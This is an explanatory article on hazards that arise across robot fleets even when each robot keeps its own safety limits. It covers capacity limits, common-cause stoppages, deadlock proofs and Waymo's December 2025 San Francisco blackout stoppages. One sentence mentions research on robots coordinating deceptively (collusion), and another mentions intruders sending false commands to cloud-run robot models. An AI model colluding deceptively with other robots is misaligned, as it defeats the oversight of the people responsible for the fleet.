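# Fleet-level hazards that per-robot safety limits cannot detect

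## Robot fleets and the safety limits on each robot

A robot fleet is a group of robots that share an operator, a control service or software, so one cause can affect many of them. Robotaxi services, warehouse carriers and pavement delivery robots all run as fleets. Each robot has its own safety system, which limits its speed, its force and how close it can come to people. Engineers mostly set and test these limits for one robot at a time. But some harms arise only when several robots act together, and can do so even when every robot stays within its limits.

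A power cut might put out the traffic lights at the end of a one-way street with two lanes and parked cars along both kerbs. A robotaxi in the left lane cannot tell when it is safe to cross the junction, so it stops at the line and asks its operator for guidance. That is the correct response, and traffic can still pass on the right. A minute later a second robotaxi arrives in the right lane and does the same, which blocks the street. An ambulance behind them cannot get through, although neither car has touched anything, exceeded a speed limit or come too close to a pedestrian. Waymo's robotaxis blocked intersections in San Francisco in much this way in December 2025, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), and another mass stoppage followed in Wuhan in March 2026.

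### The onboard safety layer

Designers put an onboard safety layer between the software that decides what a robot should do and the motors that do it. This layer is a small control program, often on its own processor, that reads the robot's speed, position and distance to nearby objects many times a second and compares the readings with fixed limits. It passes each command to the motors unchanged unless the command would break a limit, in which case it reduces the command or brakes instead. A robot's safety envelope is the set of limits on speed, force, distance and position that the layer enforces on its own robot.

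A warehouse robot that slows near people is the simplest case. In June 2026 Amazon unveiled a mobile warehouse robot that responds to conversational prompts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). With a machine of that kind, a worker's sentence passes through an AI model before it becomes movement, and nobody can list in advance every command the model might produce. A safety layer does not need the list. Suppose the model commands 1.5 metres per second and a laser scanner detects a person ahead. The robot must be able to stop before the two meet, even if the person keeps walking towards it. The distance this takes is

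d = w(t + v/a) + vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the robot's speed, w the person's walking speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the braking rate. The first term is the ground the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes, and the other two are the ground the robot covers itself. Put in some plausible values: a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds, braking at 1.5 metres per second squared. At 1.5 metres per second the robot then needs about 3.0 metres of clear floor, at 1.0 it needs 1.9, and at 0.5 it needs 1.0. So if the scanner measures two metres, the layer cuts the commanded speed to about 1.0 metre per second, and it goes on cutting as the gap closes until the robot stands still. Nothing about the task enters the calculation.

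A robotaxi also has speed and distance limits, but they do not determine what it should do at a junction where the traffic lights are out. Its software therefore estimates how reliable its reading of the scene is, and slows or stops the car when the estimate falls too low. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026), which covers the hazards of robots that take open-ended instructions, divides such run-time safeguards into those that hand the decision to a human and those that move the robot away from danger without one. The robotaxi uses both kinds at the junction, since it stops by itself and then waits for a person.

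One reason to keep the safety layer separate from the AI model is where the model runs. Sinha and colleagues point out that many robot models are too large to fit on the machine and run on remote servers instead, which gives an intruder the chance to send false motion commands or edit a warning sign out of the camera images. If the safety check ran on the same servers, one intrusion or dropped connection would remove both the command and the check. Another reason is speed. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a survey of connected humanoid robots, gives the example of GR00T N1, a robot model whose language-and-vision part runs 10 times a second while the part that generates movement runs 120 times a second. Balance and emergency braking, unlike planning, cannot tolerate the delay of a trip across a network. A separate safety layer can also be a short program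 with fixed limits, which engineers can check far more thoroughly than a large neural network. They can sometimes prove mathematically that such a program will keep a robot out of a given set of states.

### The safe stop

When a robot cannot continue, it enters a safe stop, a stable halted state that it holds until the problem clears or help arrives. Vehicle standards call this a minimal risk condition, where "risk" means the risk of a crash and does not include delay to other traffic.

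Stopping is the usual fallback because a robot can do it without a map, a network link or a working AI model, and brakes held shut by springs will keep it in place without power. To carry on slowly, it would need the same perception that may just have failed. A stationary robot can still be in the way, but it cannot run into anyone, and people nearby can see it and go round. A robotaxi will normally look for a place at the kerb first, and stop in its lane if it cannot reach one.

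Stopping safely is harder for legged robots. A wheeled robot that loses its connection can stand still, but a humanoid must keep balancing, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that a late control update can make it fall. A humanoid therefore needs power and continuous computation to stop safely, and cutting its motors may be the most dangerous option.

Even a wheeled robot that stops safely leaves part of the problem to those around it, because it takes up space on the road or floor. Its designers have assumed that others can get past and that someone is free to deal with it, which is reasonable for one robot on an ordinary day.

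### How operators run a fleet

The fleet manager is the software the operator uses to assign tasks, routes and charging. It usually runs as a cloud service, on remote servers that stay in contact with every robot. The robots report their position, battery level and faults, and receive jobs, maps and software updates.

When one robot cannot complete a task, it can create work for others. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks items from shelving units that mobile robots carry to it. In the first three months of 2025, about 19 per cent of its picking requests went to human workers because the software found no workable plan, according to 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), and the shelves then needed extra journeys, which can add to congestion on the warehouse floor. The fleet manager then has more traffic to route, even though no robot has malfunctioned.

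Fleets also depend on remote assistants, staff who answer a robot's request for guidance while its own software does the driving. They might confirm that a lane is open or suggest a way round an obstacle. In March 2026, KQED reported, Waymo had 70 such staff, some as far away as the Philippines, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is one person for every 43 cars, which works as long as the cars need help at different times. When guidance is not enough, someone has to go out to the vehicle. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, counts the pay of remote assistants and ground crews among each car's running costs, along with network communications (刘, 2026, *财报横评丨Robotaxi盈利拐点初现？*). An operator trying to make each car profitable therefore has a reason to keep those teams small.

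The company whose name is on the car may not run the whole operation. Under Pony.ai's partnership model, Pony.ai supplies cars with its driving system, a ride-hailing platform brings the customers, and a local company manages and maintains the vehicles (每经网, *小马智行三季度Robotaxi收入占比首度逼近四成，经营杠杆效应逐步显现*, 2026). Two cities can then have different fleet managers but the same driving software in every car, so a software fault can affect both fleets as if they were one.

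Waymo's recalls in late November 2026 show how many robots a shared fault can affect. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes two defects: cars had entered closed freeway lanes, and cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Each recall appeared to cover the entire fleet. Shared faults can also be repaired centrally, and a software change had fixed one of the defects before Waymo filed the recall. The freeway defect had led to eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. As an interim remedy, Waymo stopped all its cars from using freeways. A central decision can therefore restrict thousands of robots at once, but someone has to make it. Faults can also spread when robots learn from one another, and Nguyen and colleagues list this spread of unsafe learned behaviour among the risks of networking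 robots.

### Fleet sizes in 2026

Waymo's recalls covered 4,488 cars. The company plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), with a reported goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). With a month left in 2026, it had a little over half that number.

The Chinese company Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis worldwide at the end of September 2026 and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year. WeRide, a rival, had more than 2,300 a month later. Distance is the best guide to the scale of Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the search company Baidu. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) gives about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, or some 370,000 a day, and a presence in 30 cities by October. If each car covers 200 to 300 kilometres a day, which is only a guess, Apollo Go would need between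 1,200 and 1,900 cars to cover that distance.

For hazards that depend on robots meeting in the same street, the number of robots in a city matters more than the national total. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 Waymo cars in the San Francisco region, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. Dividing these numbers by the service areas gives roughly 1.4 cars per square kilometre in San Francisco, 2.9 in Los Angeles and 0.6 in Phoenix. Cars collect where the passengers are, so a busy district on a Saturday night will have many more cars per square kilometre than these averages.

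Warehouse fleets are much larger. Amazon has over a million robots, 虎嗅网 reports. Most of them move goods, and only a few thousand are arms that can pick up an item or a parcel. The Hercules, one of Amazon's standard carriers, is about 20 centimetres high and can lift about 567 kilograms, so a worker cannot push one aside if it stalls while carrying a loaded shelving unit.

Pavement delivery fleets are closer in size to the robotaxi fleets. Serve Robotics, which delivers restaurant orders in American cities, announced in December 2025 that it had deployed more than 2,000 robots. Humanoids are at an earlier stage, and the large numbers cited for them are mostly plans. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Tesla aims to be able to build up to 10 million of its Optimus robots. They expect that a single factory may operate hundreds of humanoids, and a service provider many more across homes and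 workplaces.

### What an onboard layer can check

Sinha and colleagues define physical safety in robotics as keeping the robot and its surroundings out of a set of unsafe physical conditions. Let x(t) describe the robot and its surroundings at time t, and let U be the set of unsafe states. The robot is safe if x(t) never enters U. For the warehouse robot, U contains every state in which a person is nearer than the distance d that the robot's current speed requires. Much of the mathematics of robot safety consists of methods for keeping x out of U, and those methods have worked well on cars, drones and walking robots.

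Sinha and colleagues think the older idea of safety is too narrow for robots that do many kinds of work. Limits on force and joint speed will not prevent a household robot from mixing bleach with ammonia, because the danger comes from the chemicals and the robot can mix them slowly and gently. They want designers to consider safety from the training data onwards, rather than wait until a capable robot already exists.

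The definition is wide enough to include fleet-level hazards, since "every lane of this street is blocked" is a state of the surroundings and could belong to U. But a robot's safety layer never has the whole of x, only an estimate built from its own sensor readings and the messages it receives. As Sinha and colleagues put it, a robot "cannot reason about hazards that its sensors cannot perceive". The second robotaxi at the dark junction may well detect the first one beside it, but it has no reading for how many others have stopped in the next few streets, how many requests are waiting for remote assistance, or which way the ambulance is coming. Some of those facts are on the operator's servers and some are with the city's dispatchers. Better cameras on the car would supply none of them, so a safety limit on each car does not guarantee that the street stays open.

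Sinha and colleagues consider harm from several robots at once under collusion, where robots coordinate deceptively, but the two robotaxis needed no coordination. Here, a fleet-level hazard is a possible harm that depends on what several robots do together and can arise while each stays inside its safety envelope. There are four main kinds.

- Stopped or slow robots can block a road, a pavement or an exit that any one of them would have left passable.
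- Robots that receive the same instruction or follow the same demand can gather in one place until it holds more of them than it has room for.
- Many robots can draw electricity or network capacity at the same moment and overload a supply that copes easily with each of them.
- Robots working on the same object or in the same space can jointly bring about a dangerous change, such as an overloaded floor, out of steps that are each harmless.

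## Why limits kept by every robot can still fail for the fleet

Most of these hazards come down to comparing a total with a capacity. Suppose N robots share a resource of capacity C, such as road space or electrical power, and each robot's onboard limit lets it use at most u. In the worst case every robot uses its full allowance at the same moment, which makes the total N × u. The limits on the separate robots therefore guarantee that the total stays within the capacity only when

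N × u ≤ C

If each of N robots may use up to u of a shared resource with capacity C, and N × u is larger than C, the fleet can exceed C while every robot obeys its limit. This may never happen in practice, but nothing on board the robots prevents it.

### Dividing a street among the cars

A street might have room for 20 stopped vehicles along its edges, so that a twenty-first would have to stop in the last clear lane. C is then 20, and u is 1 because each stopped car uses one place. An operator with only 15 cars in the whole town cannot fill the street alone, but Waymo's San Francisco fleet of more than 1,200 could fill it 60 times. Other people use the street too, so the capacity left for robots changes through the day. If 12 delivery vans have already stopped there, C is 8.

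The obvious fix, reducing u to C/N, is impractical. With 1,200 cars and 20 places, each car would be allowed a sixtieth of a parking space, which is too small to occupy. Each car could instead be allowed to stop for one minute in every hour, but a car that had used its minute would have to drive on even if it still could not tell whether the junction was clear. The street could also still fill up, because all 1,200 cars might stop at the same time unless someone scheduled their turns. Letting only 20 designated cars enter the street would satisfy the condition, but residents could not then take any of the other 1,180 home.

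Power and bandwidth are easier to divide than parking places, but fixed shares waste most of the supply. If each robot needs the resource 5 per cent of the time and never gets more than an equal share, C/N, then on average 95 per cent of the capacity is unused, while the robots that need it are held to a tiny share. A useful limit has to depend on what the other robots are using at that moment.

Computer scientists faced this problem long before there were robot fleets. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) considers a buffer, a temporary store that can hold at most b messages. A producer program adds messages and keeps a count s of them, a consumer program removes messages and keeps a count r, and the producer waits whenever s − r equals b. To prove that the buffer never overflows, Lamport first checks each program alone. But a fact used in checking the producer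 might stop being true when the consumer acts, so the proof must also show that neither program's actions can invalidate the facts used in checking the other.

The buffer's limit holds because the producer can read the consumer's count. A robotaxi approaching the street has no count of the cars already there. Even if it had one, two cars arriving together could both read 19 and both take the last place, so something would have to assign places one at a time.

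### Stops with a shared cause

In practice, operators let N × u far exceed C and rely on the cars not all stopping at once. How safe this is depends on why the cars stop.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 robots and each spends 0.1 per cent of its time wrongly stopped, which is about nine hours a year. On average, one robot is stopped at any given moment. If the stops are independent, so that one robot's stop makes no other stop more likely, the chance of finding exactly k robots stopped is close to

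P(k) = 1/(e × k!)

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. This gives 37 per cent for no robots, 37 per cent for one and 18 per cent for two, and after that the chances fall very fast. Adding up the terms from ten onwards gives about 1 in 9 million. A fleet like this would have ten or more robots stopped for between three and four seconds a year.

If 1 per cent of the stopped time instead comes from a cause that all the robots share, such as a failed cloud service, each robot still spends 0.1 per cent of its time stopped. But all 1,000 are now stopped together for 1 per cent of that time, which is 0.001 per cent of the year, or about five minutes. The average number stopped is still one, with independent stops contributing 0.99 of a robot and shared stops 0.01.

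| | All stops independent | 1% of stopped time shared |
|---|---|---|
| Average number stopped | 1 | 1 |
| Time per year with ten or more stopped | 3 to 4 seconds | about 5 minutes |
| Number stopped at those times | nearly always 10 or 11 | nearly always all 1,000 |

A common-cause failure is a single event that makes many machines fail at once. The calculation above uses the simplest engineering model of such failures, the beta-factor model. Engineers devised it for redundant equipment, such as a pump and its backup, which a flood could disable together. The model splits the probability q that a component is out of action into (1 − β)q, from independent faults, and βq, from events that disable every component together. In the example, q is 0.001 and β is 0.01. Because βq does not depend on the number of robots, a larger fleet has no more minutes of shared stoppage than a small one, but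 each of those minutes involves more robots.

An operator that looked only at the average time its cars spend stopped could not tell the two fleets in the table apart. A year of records might not show the difference either. Five minutes a year could come from one outage of about 53 minutes every ten years, in which case roughly nine fleets in ten would have no outage in their first year.

The model is crude because it treats a shared cause as stopping every robot, while a real fault may affect only one district or software version. The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. With β at a tenth of that value, all 1,000 robots would still be stopped for about half a minute a year, roughly nine times as long as independent faults would stop even ten at once. The shared cause also does not have to be a fault in the robots. When a power cut puts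 out the traffic lights across a district, every robotaxi there has the same good reason to stop.

### Safety and liveness

Each of those stops counts as a success for the onboard layer because the robot broke no limit. The paper in which Lamport analysed the buffer introduced two terms that help describe what the layer leaves out. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, while a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens.

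Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined the two ideas precisely in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that satisfy it. Here, α is a finite initial part of a run and β is a possible continuation.

- P is a safety property if every run outside P has some opening α after which αβ is outside P for every β. Once the bad thing has happened, nothing later can undo it.
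- P is a liveness property if every opening α has some continuation β that puts αβ in P. However badly things have gone so far, the good thing can still happen.

They also proved that every property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. "The robot never comes within half a metre of a person" is a safety property. "The ambulance eventually gets through" is a liveness property, and no observer could ever show that it had failed, because the ambulance might still get through later. "The ambulance gets through within two minutes" is a safety property under these definitions, because the failure is final once the deadline passes. So a monitoring system can check a limit on how long a street stays blocked, but not a promise that the street will eventually clear.

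The limits in a safety envelope are all safety properties, and a robot can satisfy them by standing still. The newsletter Computer Things makes a slightly too strong version of this point about software in general, that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property because it never does anything bad. Alpern and Schneider count freedom from deadlock as a safety property, with the deadlock as the bad thing, and a group of robots that are all waiting for one another violates it. But a safety envelope doesn't require freedom from deadlock, so each of those robots can stay within its own limits for as long as its battery lasts.

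A liveness failure in a single robot is mostly a nuisance to its owner. On a shared street it can endanger other people, because the ambulance can't make progress unless the robots make some too.

### Why collision limits do add up

Collision avoidance is an important exception to the argument so far, because engineers can place a limit on each robot and prove something about the whole group.

Many of the proofs use a control barrier function. This is a quantity h, calculated from the robots' positions and speeds, that is positive when they are safe and zero at the edge of danger. The controller accepts only commands for which

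dh/dt ≥ −κ(h)

where κ is a function that is zero when h is zero and rises with h. Far from danger h may fall quickly, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks to nothing as h approaches zero, so h never becomes negative. Many times a second, the controller picks the permitted command closest to the one the planning software asked for.

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, applied this to groups of wheeled robots. For two robots a distance D apart they use

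h = √(2(a₁ + a₂)(D − Dₛ)) − c

where a₁ and a₂ are the robots' maximum braking rates, Dₛ is the distance they must keep and c is the speed at which the gap is closing. If both can brake at 1.5 metres per second squared and must stay one metre apart, they may approach each other at up to 4.2 metres per second when the distance is four metres, and at 1.7 when it is one and a half. At one metre the permitted closing speed is zero. Wang and colleagues proved that if the robots start out safe and all obey the rule, no two of them ever come closer than Dₛ.

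The proof works for any number of robots because a group is free of collisions exactly when every pair in it is, so there is no group total to exceed. Each pair's limit is also divided between the two robots in proportion to how hard each can brake, and the pair stays within its limit if both keep to their shares. A robot can ignore others beyond a radius that Wang and colleagues calculated, because nothing they do from that far away can break the rule, and only a limited number of robots can fit inside that radius while keeping their distance. In their tests, the calculation on each robot took about 6 milliseconds in a group of 20 and 8 in a group of 100, while the time for a central computer to do it for all the robots rose from 12 milliseconds to 238.

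Sometimes a robot's neighbours surround it so closely that no command satisfies every limit at once. Wang and colleagues therefore designed a stricter h that always leaves each robot enough room to brake to a standstill, and proved that braking is then safe in any arrangement. The robots do not have to be alike. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) describes an earlier experiment in which three small, agile robots and one larger, slower robot swapped places across a rectangle. The small robots turned aside while the large one, which could not brake as hard, kept going.

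Almost none of this applies to the street with 20 places. Checking pairs of cars cannot enforce a limit of 20 stopped cars, because any two cars may stop there together. The twenty-first car breaks the limit by doing exactly what the other 20 did, and most of them may be out of range of its sensors. Most importantly, braking to a standstill preserves the collision guarantee when everything else fails, but in this street each car that stops takes up one of the places.

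### How robots that never collide get stuck

Even where the collision proof holds, it covers only safety. The robots may stop short of their goals and stay there.

Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, proved that in some arrangements this is bound to happen. In the simplest, two robots face each other on a straight line and each has its goal somewhere behind the other. Each robot's planner asks for movement straight ahead. The barrier function can slow that movement, but it acts along the same line, so neither robot ever receives a command with a sideways part. At first both drive freely, then one begins to slow, and then both do. From that point the distance D between them follows

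D(t)² − Dₛ² = (D(0)² − Dₛ²)e^(−γt)

where γ is a setting of the controller and t is the time since both began to slow. The right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the robots come smoothly to rest at the distance Dₛ. Making one of them pursue its goal more aggressively does not help, because the proof holds for any strength of pursuit.

Three robots also deadlock if they start at the corners of an equilateral triangle, have goals on the opposite side and use equal settings. Grover and colleagues tested this with three small wheeled robots, which got stuck until someone intervened by hand. The researchers describe the deadlock as a balance of forces, in which each robot's goal pulls it forward and its neighbours, at exactly distance Dₛ, push it back.

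A small nudge can free robots that are stuck in perfect alignment, but Grover and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees they will not get stuck again a moment later. Robots can also get stuck without perfect symmetry, which is only the easiest case to prove. The number of arrangements in which a group can be stuck grows combinatorially with the number of robots, so crowded floors have many more of them.

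Wang and colleagues had already proposed a remedy similar to a rule of the road in their 2017 paper. A stuck robot adjusts its command so that all the robots involved begin to circle clockwise round one another. This works when the robot still has some permitted movement. If its neighbours' limits leave it none, it stays where it is, and the paper gives no solution for that case. Robots that do get moving may also keep dodging one another without ever reaching their destinations, a condition known as livelock.

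Circling takes space, which a corridor or a warehouse aisle may not have. *FORMULA* (2026) describes a controller for robot teams whose barrier functions are neural networks. Its safety limits can also stall the team, especially in narrow passages. The designers added a separate routine that detects when a robot's safety limits dominate while its speed is near zero, and temporarily moves that robot's target.

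A more thorough approach is to rule deadlock out. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) does this for robots whose corridors cross. A central controller collects every robot's position and speed and calculates all their accelerations together, using a table of preferences for which robot should yield to which. Whenever all the robots are at rest, the controller commands at least one to accelerate, provided that one robot outranks all the others and every robot's own planner proposes moving. Like the buffer, this guarantee therefore needs information about the whole group.

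It also assumes that the robots carry out their commands. In a simulation with two robots, the one with priority broke down ten metres before the centre of the crossing, and the other went through first. If the robot with priority breaks down inside the crossing, the other stops at the edge and waits. The robots don't collide, but the crossing stays blocked until something removes the broken one.

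### Deterministic and emergent harm

Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026), in *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety*, divide the harm robots can do into deterministic and emergent. Deterministic harm has a cause that engineers can trace and usually reproduce, such as a brake that overheats or an arm that moves past its joint limit and crushes something. Testing before deployment can find much of it, and backup hardware or formal proofs can prevent it. Emergent harm comes from interactions and can occur even when every robot works as designed. Their examples include warehouse robots that deadlock, delivery robots that change how pedestrians move through a city, and farm robots that raise yields while degrading the life in the soil.

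Emergent harm overlaps heavily with fleet-level hazards, but a harm can be both emergent and traceable to a fault in one component. When a failed cloud service stops 1,000 cars, for example, the fault is in the service, but the stopped cars together block the streets.

Some emergent harm is easy to predict from first principles. Grover and colleagues proved, before either of their two robots had moved, that the robots would get stuck, and anyone who knows N, u and C can check whether a fleet can fill a street. Odinokov and Yavorskiy, however, argue that emergent harm is much harder to predict, and that dealing with it means relying less on models built from first principles and more on data. Data would be more useful where the interactions are too complex for a proof, as with pedestrians who change their routes to avoid robots.

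The method they propose starts by listing everything that needs protection and how each item could come to harm. Engineers turn this list into specific scenarios, simulate thousands of variations and use the results to train the robot's models. For fleets, they suggest generating thousands of warehouse layouts so that a model learns to recognise the early signs of a deadlock, but they do not test this. Their worked example is a humanoid in a kindergarten that must place cans at least 10 centimetres from the edge of a table, a rule that one robot can keep without any information about the others.

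## Robotaxis that stopped together in San Francisco and Wuhan

Robotaxis had stopped in groups before the two mass stoppages of 2025 and 2026. In June 2022, a group of cars from Cruise, then controlled by General Motors, halted at a San Francisco junction and blocked it for about two hours, until staff came to move them. Another group stalled in 2023 after losing its wireless connection. San Francisco's transport and fire chiefs had reported dozens of cases of robotaxis stopped in traffic before California approved their commercial service in August 2023, according to Fortune. By December 2025, Waymo had hundreds of cars in the city, so a single cause could stop cars on many streets on the same evening.

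### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On that Saturday a fire at a substation of the electricity company PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxis to carry passengers. The filing covers noon to 11 pm, when 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), filed two weeks later, adds clock times from the fire and emergency dispatch records.

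The first traffic signals failed around noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before going. According to Waymo, this caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. But when firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, they found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for the units behind them. The city's record gives no reason for that stop, which may have been unrelated to a dark signal.

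At about 3 pm, Waymo began calling some cars back to its depots because its own buildings had lost power. Around the same time, the city's 911 dispatchers started calling the company's hotline for emergency services. An hour later, Waymo was still telling the San Francisco Chronicle that its cars were serving the city, according to the newspaper's later story in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

Requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume at about 5 pm. The assistants fell behind, and some cars sat at dark junctions waiting for an answer. At 5:14 pm dispatchers sent an ambulance to an address near 7th Street, and a disabled Waymo car blocked it on the way. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 to have the car moved, and called again at 5:55 to ask when a crew would arrive.

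By then there was also a fire in Chinatown. At 5:32 pm and again at 5:37, the city messaged robotaxi companies to avoid the area, but a Waymo car blocked Grant Avenue and held up a fire crew. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later. Meanwhile, Mayor Daniel Lurie had begun texting Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about the car.

Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm, yet the city received most of its reports of stuck robotaxis between 6 and 8 pm. One reason is that trips already under way continued. Waymo's incident response manager, Sam Cooper, later told city supervisors that the company's protocol was to get riders to their destinations, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Empty cars returning to a depot also have to cross dark junctions, and may request confirmation at any of them. At 8:24 pm Mawakana told the mayor that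 the places he had listed were clear, and that every car had pulled over or was heading back. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

### 1,593 stops by at most 829 cars

Waymo's filing gives 1,593 stoppage events for that evening among the 829 cars that entered the area, an average of just under two per car. A stoppage event is California's term for a stop of 120 seconds or more in which a driverless vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. Many accounts instead mention 1,500 stalled robotaxis. KQED wrote of "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, used a similar figure in its summary of the city's hearing, but both mistook stops for cars.

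In over 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Someone had to fetch the car in the rest, at most 64, and some of those cars had parked out of the way of traffic. The count also includes stops unrelated to dark signals, such as a car waiting at a congested merge or behind another stationary vehicle. Waymo therefore argues that the total does not indicate its effect on traffic. That is partly fair, but a robotaxi waiting behind another stopped robotaxi still takes up a lane.

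The number of cars stopped at the same moment is less certain because it depends on how long each stop lasted. If every stop had lasted two minutes, the total would be 53 hours, or an average of about five cars stopped at any moment over the 11 hours. If the stops had averaged 20 minutes, that figure would be 48 cars. The peak would have been higher than the average because most of the stops fell within a few hours of the evening. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined to tell the hearing how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, so the peak could have been from a few dozen cars to several hundred.

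Most crossings went well. Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days later, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. Even if every recorded stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings.

### The effect on emergency services

On 2 March 2026, a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors questioned Waymo about the evening. By then the city had established that its dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline between about 3 and 8 pm, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. They spent most of that time on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. KQED reported that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and emergency crews made two, while SFCTA's summary gives a total of at least 63. The city's filing mentions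 at least four incidents in which emergency crews moved a car.

SFMTA found 42 separate reports of robotaxi trouble between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. A quarter of the 42 mentioned more than one robotaxi. In seven cases a stationary Waymo car blocked a city public transport vehicle, once for 41 minutes.

These figures probably leave out a lot, because staff in an emergency have more urgent work than recording which company's car is in the way. The agency also admits that it cannot cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. The 911 centre took 3,978 calls that day, about 40 per cent more than usual, and the large majority had nothing to do with robotaxis. The ambulance and the two fires are firmer evidence because the dispatch records link a particular car to a particular crew.

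According to SFCTA, Waymo told the hearing that the surge in assistance requests that slowed its remote assistants had also delayed its hotline answers. A dispatcher trying to report the most urgent car therefore had to wait because of requests from the others. This had happened on a smaller scale on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

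### How a queue for help grows

A simple queue model shows how a team of assistants that copes on ordinary days can fall hopelessly behind within minutes. Suppose c assistants each spend S minutes on a request, and a car drives for T minutes on average before it asks again. If no car ever has to wait, each makes one request every T + S minutes, so N cars together make N/(T + S) requests a minute. The assistants can answer at most c/S a minute. The two rates are equal when the number of cars is

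N* = c(1 + T/S)

This is a closed queue, meaning that the same cars alternate between driving and requesting help. With more than N* cars, the c assistants are always busy and together answer only c/S requests a minute, which is enough to keep cT/S cars driving. Another c cars are with an assistant, and the remaining N − N* are waiting.

The numbers in this example are illustrative because the real ones are not public. Senator Edward Markey's office asked seven American companies in February 2026 how often their cars need help, and all seven refused to say, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The example assumes a fleet of 800 cars and 30 assistants who each need one minute per request.

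| | Ordinary day | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of driving between requests (T) | 120 | 10 |
| Number of cars at which a queue forms (N*) | 3,630 | 330 |
| Cars driving | 793 | 300 |
| Cars with an assistant | 7 | 30 |
| Cars waiting | almost none | 470 |
| Average wait for an answer | almost none | about 16 minutes |

On the ordinary day, fewer than a quarter of the assistants are busy, so a manager might reasonably think the team is too large. During the blackout, every assistant is busy and more than half the fleet is stopped, although no car has a fault.

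The queue also grows quickly. If T suddenly falls from 120 minutes to 10, the cars at first make about 79 requests a minute and the assistants answer 30. About 175 cars are waiting after five minutes, 290 after ten minutes, and 445 after half an hour. The growth slows only because a car already waiting cannot make another request.

To prevent any queue, the operator would need 73 assistants, answers that took 23 seconds, cars that asked only once every 26 minutes, or no more than 330 cars in the area. By comparison, Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any given time for its whole fleet, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026).

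Sending the cars back to their depots doesn't clear the queue at once either. Suppose every car is 20 minutes' drive from a depot and still asks for help every ten minutes. The 500 cars that are waiting or with an assistant each need one answer now, and all 800 will need about two more on the way. Giving those 2,100 answers would take 30 assistants 70 minutes. Reports in San Francisco peaked in the two hours after the suspension, which would fit such a backlog, but people may also have reported cars that had been standing there for some time.

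The real overload was either milder than the example or much shorter. In the model, the assistants answer 30 requests a minute, each after a wait of about 16 minutes, which would produce 1,800 reportable stops in an hour. San Francisco had 1,593 in 11 hours, from all causes. The model also assumes that the cars never get in one another's way, but how many stopped cars a street can hold before it closes depends on its layout.

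### What Waymo changed

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The blackout produced too many requests in too short a time. By 30 January the company had made two changes. Its staff now receive an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner. They can also mark a region as blacked out, which tells the cars there why the signals are dark and reduces their confirmation requests.

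In the queue model, the blackout marking increases T. This could be very effective, because the threshold rises almost in proportion to T and no extra staff are needed. The alert has no effect until someone decides how to respond, but an operator who sees the surge after five minutes can start removing cars when 175 are waiting instead of 445. The filing does not give the level of requests at which Waymo would suspend service, or any figures for how well either change works.

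Both changes also apply only to dark signals. A flood or an earthquake might cause every car to send a different question to the assistants, who would have to answer them all. Waymo told the supervisors that it could add assistants as demand rose and that it had improved staffing for large incidents. Cooper could not say how many people it had added. KQED reported that he also would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into the cars' software, the remedy the fire and emergency departments wanted.

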